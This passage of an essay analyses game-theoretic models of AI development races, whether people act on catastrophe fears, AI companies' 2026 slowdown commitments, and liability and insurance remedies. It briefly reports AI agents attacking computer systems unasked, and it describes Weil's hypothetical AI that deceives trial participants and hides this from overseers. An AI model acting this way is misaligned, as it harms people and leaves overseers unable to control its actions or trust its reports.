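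But in Abraham and colleagues' model, no value of c is large enough to rule out the race. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the loss c whatever the other does, so c doesn't affect the other's decision. The harm from catastrophe drops out in the same way in Tan's model. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful state can still prevent the disaster by winning. Their model therefore differs from Abraham and colleagues' on whether the world is safe once a careful developer has won. Roussel and colleagues concede that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. If it did so recklessly, Abraham and colleagues' assumption would be closer to the truth.

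Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If both play grim trigger, a country that accelerates first gains from its head start only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but both are certain to pay c in the end. If we ignore any profits made before AGI, restraint lasts as long as:

(chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

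With c at 10, the countries in the example can sustain restraint if that chance is below 62.5%, although they raced with the same numbers when they chose only once. Expecting AGI very soon can therefore break an agreement even if nobody expects a catastrophe any sooner, because it leaves less time to punish a cheat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of this race to dangers that build up over time, and concludes that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

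In all these models, governments act on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see it as increasingly bad, citing a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. These events suggest that officials took the danger seriously, although the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. We can't tell from this evidence whether officials think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as losing to a rival or twenty times as bad, and the models require that ratio.

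### How much trust do rivals need?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would let one country overpower all others. If so, rivals have a reason to attack the leading country before it finishes. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. The paper concludes that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence.

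They illustrate this with a payoff table. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table gives the 2 to the side that held back, but their text requires the reverse.) If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 10q and racing has an expected payoff of 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%.

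Katzke and Futerman infer that an agreement could survive even if inspectors missed many violations. That conclusion depends on their valuing shared restraint at 10, a number they chose to illustrate the argument. If shared restraint were worth only 3, each side would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would show restraint.

They also describe a case in which a state that cares only about its survival would race. In their example, the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it. The United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it prefers the 10% risk.

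The conclusion changes if extinction is sufficiently worse than defeat. If a Chinese system would also carry a 10% chance of loss of control, the United States should hold back when it considers extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination. The physicist Arthur Compton would easily have met this condition. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said that slavery under the Nazis was better than taking such a chance.

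In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter.

| Argument added | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
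| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The added danger in the second row makes the race worse for everyone but leaves each side with the same reason to race. Only the later changes remove the advantage of racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached this point sooner, because a state that races alone can also lose control of its system. Counting that danger would lower the second column as well as the third.

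Their doubts about domination are reasonable, since a rival could steal the leading system, sabotage the data centres or stay close enough behind to defend itself. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. But in the final table, racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself.

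### Two firms that can watch each other

A shared danger does the most to slow rivals down in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each can see and respond to what the other does. Safety work advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Both firms face a risk of disaster only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety work has reached, and this risk may grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not end the danger at once, because safety work has to catch up first.

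Let a be the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it develops at full speed, and b the rate at which they shrink when its rival does. Since a is larger than b, both firms' profits grow if they race together. Let r be the discount rate, and λ the hazard above the line, which for now is constant. For two firms that start level and exactly on the line, each dollar of yearly profit is worth:

Pacing forever: 1 / (r − g(a − b))

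Racing forever: 1 / (r − (a − b) + λ)

If the hazard grows as the firms move further from safety, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing forever worth as much as it is under the changing one. The effective hazard is an average of the hazards over time, with more weight on the times that contribute most to the value of the firm's profits.

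Pacing together is worth at least as much to each firm as racing together if the effective hazard is at or above (1 − g)(a − b). This cutoff is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to g. Its own slower progress lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)a, but its rival's slower progress raises it by (1 − g)b. Below the cutoff, each firm would rather both raced, so the threat of a permanent race would not deter it from racing.

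A firm that slows down alone gives up the full (1 − g)a, the second cutoff, because its rival does not slow down in return. If the effective hazard is above this cutoff, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The units are arbitrary, but if one unit of time is 20 years, the cutoffs are 2.5% and 5% a year.

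| Effective hazard | The same per year | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 2.5% | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.5% to 5% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Above 5% | Pacing, but not endless racing |

In the middle range, each firm would rather pace together but can't bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, in which one firm is on the safety line and its rival is slightly behind. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit. If it keeps to the line until its rival catches up, and the rival then races on, the leader has to race too and gets only 0.3396, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety.

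If the rival would instead catch up and then pace too, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 under their formulas. Two firms that start level and pace from the beginning get 0.4 each. The danger is the same in every case, and only the rival's response differs. People may be slow to trust a rival. In the laboratory race described earlier, players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had just done so.

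The gap between the cutoffs depends on how much each firm's progress hurts the other. If b rises from 1 to 1.9, nearly as high as a, racing together brings almost no growth and the lower cutoff falls to 0.05. The upper cutoff stays at 1 because a firm that slows alone still loses just as much. Such fierce competition makes an agreement to pace very attractive but also leaves a wide range of danger levels at which mistrust can keep both firms racing.

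Faster safety work also favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms that keep to the line give up less growth. Racing also becomes less dangerous, because racing firms move away from safety more slowly, and this weakens the reason to pace. But Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong.

Even when pacing is stable, firms that are already too far above the line won't return to it. Suppose the hazard above the line is a constant 0.9, or 4.5% a year, and the discount rate is the same as before, or 15% a year. Two evenly matched firms should then stop and wait for safety only if it will catch up within about two and a half years. Otherwise, they should keep racing until disaster ends their profits. So someone who thinks AI is already far ahead of safety should expect less restraint from profit-seeking firms than someone who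 thinks AI is about to cross the line.

### Danger from racing and danger from elsewhere

In this model, all risk above the safety line is own-action risk for the two firms together, since they can avoid it by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh do not include background risk, but we can infer from their results that a hazard threatening both firms at any speed would simply add to the discount rate.

Fudenberg and Koh show that a higher discount rate favours racing if the hazard grows with distance from the line. A race is then almost safe at first and becomes dangerous later, and a firm that discounts heavily gives little weight to the later danger. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the line, the discount rate has no effect on the cutoffs, because it appears in both the value of pacing and the value of racing and cancels when we compare them.

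The next table applies this to their example, again counting 20 years as one unit of time. The first column of results assumes the hazard rises in proportion to the distance. Pacing is possible above 2.5%, and endless racing is unstable above 5%.

| Change to the example | Effective hazard if danger grows with distance | Effective hazard if danger is constant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% a year | 4.5% a year |
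| Racing is twice as dangerous | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Added background hazard, equal to 20% over ten years | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| Added background hazard, equal to 50% over five years | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All three changes make the firms more pessimistic about the future. The first makes endless racing unstable, while the other two either leave the cutoff comparison unchanged or weaken the case for pacing. Moderate background risk has a small effect, but a hazard of about 17% a year would make stable pacing impossible in the first column. Like Gan's estimates of how discounting affects a race, the small effect of moderate risk suggests that doubt about the future is seldom the main reason for racing.

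Even a constant background risk can matter if the firms have already crossed the line. By pausing, they give up growth now for safety later, which they may not survive to enjoy. With a background risk of 50% over five years, the longest wait they should accept falls from about two and a half years to about 15 months.

### Why a shared disaster stops some rivals and not others

In Tan's model, the rival deploys whatever happens, so the harm from a shared disaster cancels out. But the prospect of that harm can stop a race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the firms respond to each other.

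The cancellation also occurs in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose a firm is level with a rival that will always race. The rival alone then determines how far AI gets ahead of safety. The firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down, so it should race no matter how high the hazard is. Only a firm that is ahead can make both of them safer by slowing down on its own, and only until its rival catches up.

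Fudenberg and Koh leave several reasons to race out of their model. A firm can never put its rival out of business or dictate terms to it, however far ahead it gets. Neither firm thinks its own systems are safer than its rival's, so neither races to stop a less safe rival from winning. Safety work requires no resources from the firms, whereas Gan's companies have to take computing power away from research to do it.

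In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, so an accident that bankrupted both firms would count as much as one that killed everyone. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider harm would slow down more readily.

Their cutoffs could also be very high for a fast-growing industry. If racing let both companies double their profits every year, and pacing halved the rate of growth, the lower cutoff would be about 35% a year. That is close to the 40% implied by the most pessimistic published forecast. But the model isn't designed for such fast growth. It assumes that growth continues forever, so it needs a discount rate higher than the growth rate, which here means more than 69% a year.

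Finally, the firms in the main version see each other's progress immediately. A firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

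## Do AI developers, investors and the public act as if catastrophe were near?

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in *The Atlantic*, reported that Soares doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to last that long. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave Wong a similar reason but added that if people are still around by then, AI may do all the work.

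Many people with similar fears do save. In online discussions of AI risk, one person who had come to expect powerful AI about 20 years sooner compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. This person still saved for retirement but was spending more freely, seeing friends more often, donating only to efforts to prevent extinction and moving into a career in AI. Another regretted every pension contribution. An alignment researcher said in 2022 that nobody at his workplace contributed more than the minimum to a pension. Some people had decided against having children because they expected the children to die young, while others thought of having children without saving up first.

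Such accounts don't show how common each response is, since people who changed nothing have less reason to write about it. But the responses they describe are more gradual than what Oster and colleagues found among people at risk of Huntington disease, who mostly lived as if they were healthy unless they were sure they were not.

### How much should a pessimist save?

In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, Denkenberger (2025) suggests that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, then save that percentage of what they would normally save. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

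The rule treats savings as useless once such AI arrives. Even if that is right, the best amount to save also depends on how much the saver would suffer from being poor if the AI doesn't arrive. The table shows this for someone who would normally save 10% of their income, in a simple model with one period of work and one of retirement.

| Chance that savings will be useful | Denkenberger's rule | Best saving rate if an extra dollar matters twice as much when spending halves | Best saving rate if it matters four times as much |
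|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The rule works well for the first saver, but it sets saving too low for the second, who has more to fear from a poor old age.

Pessimists who pay into a pension may still believe their own forecasts, though skeptics sometimes argue otherwise. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, a cautious saver should cut their saving only from 10% to about 7%, which an observer might not notice. The skeptics' argument is fairer at 99%. The psychologist Paul Bloom once asked a computer scientist who gave a 99% chance of extinction within about ten years whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, and the man avoided the question. If he was saving normally, the 1% chance of survival can't justify it, but habit, tax relief or a wish not to look eccentric to the people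 he was trying to persuade might explain it.

Career changes into safety research are better evidence of belief than pension decisions, because they require a larger sacrifice. But discounting can't explain them, since someone who thought catastrophe was near and unavoidable would have no reason to spend their remaining years on this work. People who make this change must think that some of the danger can still be removed, or feel obliged to try.

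### Fear, hope and ordinary money trouble

The public's savings are much harder to interpret. Fortune cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 55% of American adults had enough set aside to cover three months of expenses, down from 59% in 2021. It attributes Americans' difficulty in saving partly to inflation and weak wage growth, and nothing in the figures suggests that fear of AI contributed. In the same article, Musk advises people not to save, but he does so because he hopes for abundance. People who fear losing their jobs to AI have reason to save more.

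Looking at several decisions together could help separate these beliefs.

| What a person expects | Saving | Long degree course | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Less | Less worthwhile | Some decide against, others stop waiting |
| Losing their job to AI | More | Change to a subject that AI threatens less | Harder to afford |
| Plenty for everyone | Less | Less needed for income, still enjoyable | Easier to afford |

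A survey that asked only whether AI had changed people's saving could mislead. People who feared catastrophe might save less while those who feared unemployment might save more, so the average could show no change even if both groups had reacted. Polls about whether AI might destroy humanity, by contrast, record what people believe but not whether they act on it.

### Interest rates

If investors shared such beliefs, interest rates should be high, since Chow and colleagues argue that expecting either extinction or rapid growth pushes them up. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation, r, is:

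r = ρ + h + θg

The interest rate is ρ + h + θg, where ρ is pure time preference, h is the hazard rate, g is the expected growth of spending, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, g at 2%, θ at 1 and no hazard, the interest rate is 3%. Adding a 20% chance of extinction over ten years would raise it to 5.2%. If there were no hazard but expected growth were 30% a year, it would instead be 31%.

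We couldn't tell from a high rate which of the two outcomes investors expected, but a low rate would be evidence against both. Chow and colleagues also used survey data from many countries to show that long-term rates rise with expected growth, as the formula predicts. They proposed using real interest rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell for both government and corporate bonds and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had made investors expect extinction or explosive growth sooner. In the paper's model, the fall in yields means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or gave less weight to extreme outcomes, whether extinction or an end to scarcity.

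Those investors may still have believed in powerful AI. Bond prices already reflect what investors expect, so a release that is impressive but slightly worse than they had hoped can lower yields. The model also treats the economy as one household, which leaves out workers who save more because they fear for their wages. If Maresca is right that safe interest rates can fall close to zero while growth rises sharply, low rates are weak evidence against transformative AI, but they are still evidence against a widespread expectation of extinction.

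### Why investors can't easily bet on extinction

A contract that paid $1 million if humanity died out by 2035 would be worth nothing, even to a buyer who was certain of extinction, because nobody could collect. A trader can profit from a smaller disaster by betting against shares or buying gold, but only if markets still exist and someone can pay the winnings.

People can bet on catastrophe by paying the pessimist first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone. If humanity survives until 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. At a discount rate of 3%, a certain $200 in 13 years was worth about $136 when the bet began, so Yudkowsky gains from the bet if he puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above about 27%.

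The bet amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation, so a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead. But banks won't lend people all their future wages to spend now, which limits how far pessimists can push up interest rates. Pessimists who act on their beliefs also run down their wealth, so their share of the market shrinks each year the world survives.

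A trader who expects catastrophe could make money by selling long-term bonds before other investors become frightened and interest rates rise, but only if this happens early enough to spend the profit. If most people would notice the danger only in its last week, someone who correctly foresaw it years earlier would gain almost nothing by trading on it. Low interest rates therefore suggest that the people with most of the money do not expect extinction soon, but they are poor evidence about whether those people are right.

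### Why build something that might end the world?

Dario Amodei has explained more fully than most leaders of AI companies why he is building a technology he considers dangerous. In his September essay, he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This reason for haste depends, as in Jones's model, on how many people will die of other causes while they wait for the technology, rather than on expecting a catastrophe.

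His second reason is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In January, according to Semafor, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His third is that a careful company can improve the rest of the industry through what he calls a race to the top. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

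Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the field and that a company can influence others without leading, though less strongly. His third reason therefore explains why Anthropic builds AI at all better than it explains why Anthropic needs to lead.

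Profit is another motive, and Amodei has acknowledged its power. Quartz notes that in his January essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

### The September appeal

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

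Amodei proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

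Employees had done much of the groundwork. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had appeared in July, and its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's, Jared Kaplan. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

Critics questioned Amodei's motive for urging an AI slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

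### What the companies had done by December

| 2026 | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised access for outside evaluators |
| 22 November | OpenAI | Published a measure of its models' progress and proposed common limits |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones, and a delay to its next model |
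| 30 November | OpenAI | Proposed two safety principles for the whole industry |
| 4 December | Anthropic | Published the same measure for its own models |

The most concrete of these is Anthropic's delay in training its next model. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of building the model, by at least six weeks, until January at the earliest.

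The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants governments to require at first. It applies to every new model that advances the frontier and could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei argues that the shorter wait still prevents the tightest loop, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends, according to InfoQ's Chinese-language article *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

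The difference between a 14-day wait and a 60-day wait matters because new models may arrive only weeks apart. A Chinese technology outlet, 机器之心, reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The last is well ahead of the company's best public model. The three dates are about six weeks apart on average. If new models keep arriving at that pace, a 14-day wait would hold back each one for about a third of the time until the next. A 60-day wait would be longer than the whole interval, so no model could help build its immediate successor.

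Under the common limits that OpenAI proposed, each company would promise not to let its models pass a certain level until it could understand and monitor them well enough. The level would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out drawbacks, including that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay under the limit while making its models much more capable.

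Outside evaluators could help check such promises, but companies still control much of what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. A company would have reason to withhold such evidence whether it feared reckless rivals or wanted to protect its profits.

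### Impatience, rivals, profit or disbelief?

Impatience explains the companies' behaviour least well. Between January and September, Amodei came to see the danger as more urgent, and he responded by asking everyone to slow down. If expecting a catastrophe had mainly made him want to profit before it came, he would have had no reason to ask for a law that would delay his own company.

The six-week delay is weak evidence of patience, because even a company that expected disaster soon would lose little by waiting that long. At a discount rate of 10% a year, postponing all future profits by six weeks reduces their value by about 1.1%. Adding a hazard of disaster of 13.9% a year raises the loss to only 2.7%.

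A one-year delay would be a better test. If it halved a 20% risk of catastrophe, the company's chance of survival would rise from 80% to 90%, making its future worth 12.5% more. At a 10% discount rate, waiting would reduce that value by about 9.5%, so a company with no rivals should accept the delay. If the company also faced an extra 13.9% annual hazard that the delay would not reduce, waiting would reduce the value by about 21%, and the company should refuse. Amodei writes that slowing down by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so someone who shares his view and still rejects a delay that would bind every company may be impatient.

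Fear of a rival explains why Anthropic would ask for a legally required delay of 60 to 90 days but impose only 14 days on itself. Profit could also explain the gap. A rule that bound everyone might protect a leading company from newcomers, as the critics suspect, while a short voluntary delay would cost it little. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. A lower perceived risk of catastrophe is unlikely to explain the rise, because investors would have had to raise their estimate of the chance of survival from, say, 80% to about 86% after one company postponed one model. They may have expected favourable regulation, or been buying back shares that had fallen below their initial price the week before.

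Disbelief is the hardest motive to rule out, since a leader who privately thought the danger was small could make the same statements. But it doesn't easily explain why so many of the companies' researchers signed the letter in July, when the public was less alarmed and the researchers had little to gain. Their employers may be less convinced of the danger than they are.

Several future choices would help to separate these explanations:

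- **Impatience:** An impatient company would avoid data centres that take many years to pay for themselves, and its staff would prefer cash now to a larger amount in shares they could sell only years later.
- **Fear of a rival:** A company that races out of fear should slow down once it has reliable evidence that its rivals have done so.
- **Profit:** A company protecting its profits should support limits that preserve its lead and oppose equally safe ones that let competitors catch up.
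- **Disbelief:** A company that doubts the danger should carry on as before when tests reveal serious problems in its own models, unless customers or regulators find out.

In January, Anthropic may face a version of the last two tests. If its safety work is still unfinished and Google has moved ahead, a further delay would hurt Anthropic far more than the first delay.

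## Which rules and agreements work on people who doubt there will be a future?

The companies' voluntary steps in 2026 required little sacrifice. A rule that demands more has to give a company a reason to comply, and most of the usual reasons depend on future consequences, such as a lawsuit or a lost reputation.

Suppose a company could save $100 million by skipping a safety test, but skipping it adds a 1% chance of a disaster that does $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would run the test. If the company owns only $5 billion, it expects to pay at most $50 million, so it comes out ahead financially by skipping the test. If the disaster would also destroy the courts, the company expects to pay nothing.

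Doubt about the future makes a penalty less of a deterrent even when the disaster is survivable and the company can pay in full. If the case takes five years, and managers see a 50% chance that some other catastrophe will make money worthless before the case ends, the expected penalty falls from $500 million to $250 million. Remedies therefore work better on such people the sooner they impose a loss.

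| Remedy | When the company first pays | What the remedy assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation after a disaster | Often years after the harm | The courts survive and the company has the money |
| Punitive damages after a smaller accident | After that accident | A smaller accident comes before the catastrophe |
| Compulsory insurance | From the day of release | Insurers can put a price on the danger |
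| Bond | Before release | Someone can test whether a system is safe |
| Licence | Before release, through delay | The same, and the state can stop unlicensed releases |
| Share of the prize for the loser | After someone wins | The winner keeps the promise |

### Lawsuits or prior rules

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of lawsuits and safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies understand the danger better than officials do, because it lets the companies choose their own precautions. It also saves administrative costs, since courts act only when something goes wrong. Safety rules set in advance work better when those who cause harm couldn't pay for all of it or might never be sued.

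For an AI catastrophe, these considerations conflict. The companies know far more about their systems than any regulator, but none of them could pay for a global disaster. Lawyers call someone who can't pay in full "judgment proof", and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses why such people take too little care. His *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone.

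The Trump administration has so far preferred liability law to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would do more. Legal experts told Eastland that this law may be too weak, and few precedents settle whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes harm. Courts could settle that over time for ordinary accidents, but not for a catastrophe whose damages nobody can pay.

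### Damages for a near miss

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for catastrophes that haven't happened. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that when an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages to the victims' compensation.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, tricks people into taking a dangerous drug and hides this from its overseers. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which is split among the victims, so each receives an extra $20 million.

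A $2 billion award is large enough only if a smaller accident was almost certain to happen before any catastrophe. If the chance of one was 10%, the company could expect to pay only $200 million when it decided whether to use the system, while the risk cost everyone else $2 billion. The court would have to award $20 billion to close that gap.

American courts would resist even the smaller figure. They normally require proof of malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are many times the victims' losses. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the losses. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. He answers the objection that a jury can't estimate the chance of something that didn't happen by saying that a regulator has to make the same estimate earlier, before anyone has seen how the system fails.

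Punitive damages come before the catastrophe, which is their main advantage over compensation, but pessimists will still discount them. If a case takes four years, managers who see a 50% chance of catastrophe within five years will treat a $2 billion award as if it were about $1.1 billion, and those who see a 70% chance within three years will treat it as about $0.4 billion.

The proposal also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, as Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024). Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil answers that damages should be highest for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also do most to prevent a catastrophe.

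Liability can do little to limit racing. Weil gives the example of Meta releasing a model openly, Chinese laboratories learning from it, and OpenAI then rushing out a system that causes harm. Meta's release contributed to the harm, but no court would make Meta pay for it. Lawsuits also have little effect on governments, which can exempt themselves from liability and whose officials don't pay the damages.

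### Letting an insurer set the price

Weil would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A company that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to insure itself couldn't release its system. The premium would depend on how dangerous the insurer thinks the system is. This fixes part of the timing problem, because the premium is due every year and even a manager who expects the world to end in three years has to pay it.

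An insurer will never pay a claim for human extinction, so it has no reason to charge for that risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that nobody can insure commercially against extinction, but argues that it is likely to share some causes with survivable catastrophes, so an insurer that worked to prevent those would also help to prevent extinction. This is plausible for an AI system that escapes human control by accident, but less so for one that behaves well until it is strong enough to overpower humans.

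Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In mid-2025, he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, but that several start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have had to raise the money from investors (this should now be easier for Anthropic, whose shares trade publicly). Trout therefore thinks inability to pay is a smaller problem than the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, and competitors benefiting from safety research they haven't paid for.

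Whether compulsory insurance would help depends on its design. Trout describes a bad version in which many companies must each buy about $100 million of cover, insurers can exclude most serious risks, and the largest developers use their own insurance subsidiaries, which have little reason to police their parent companies. In his better version, a few leading developers must insure against catastrophes with a single specialised insurer, preferably one they own together. Each would then lose money if another were careless.

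Nuclear power offers a precedent. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts its premiums based on what the inspectors find. Insurers have done worse with dangers they had not imagined, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, but the company did not fund this research.

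*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a jointly owned insurer that would enforce standards, review members' accidents and pool safety research. Such an insurer probably won't appear without a law. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that insurers are pulling back from AI. Trout expects that any insurers willing to cover catastrophes would charge more than 10% of the cover each year, or over $2 billion a year for $20 billion of cover.

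*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests bringing in outside investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the full amount in advance, earn a high return as long as no disaster happens, and lose their money if one does. The bond's price would also show how likely investors think a disaster is, but only for disasters that leave a working bond market, for the same reason that nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

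### Money the company can lose before anything goes wrong

Tan proposes that a developer deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying AGI. The custodian would return the money if the developer deployed safely. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the money, whether or not a disaster followed.

Tan's answer to the objection that no court can collect a fine after extinction is that missing paperwork triggers the penalty, so the authorities can collect it while everyone is alive. Tan adds that a developer can't tell whether a failure would be survivable, so a penalty for recklessness discourages both survivable and unsurvivable failures. The first point is enough by itself, since the developer loses the money whether or not a failure would be survivable.

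How large must the bond be? In Tan's model of two rival states, with a deployment cost of 10, an 80% chance of success and a catastrophe that costs each state 100, deployment is good for the two together only if the prize exceeds 62.5. But each state races once it exceeds 12.5. Tan calculates that a bond of 200, twice the cost of catastrophe to one state, would raise the race threshold to 62.5:

(10 + 0.2 × 200) / 0.8 = 62.5

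The 0.2 is the chance that the AGI fails, so under the formula the bond is lost only after a failure. In Tan's text, it is lost after any uncertified deployment. If the loss is certain, a bond of 40 has the same effect, because (10 + 40) / 0.8 is also 62.5. This is a fifth of the bond the formula requires, but still unaffordable if the catastrophe is global ruin. Tan accepts that no company or state could post the full amount and argues that a smaller bond would still discourage some reckless deployments.

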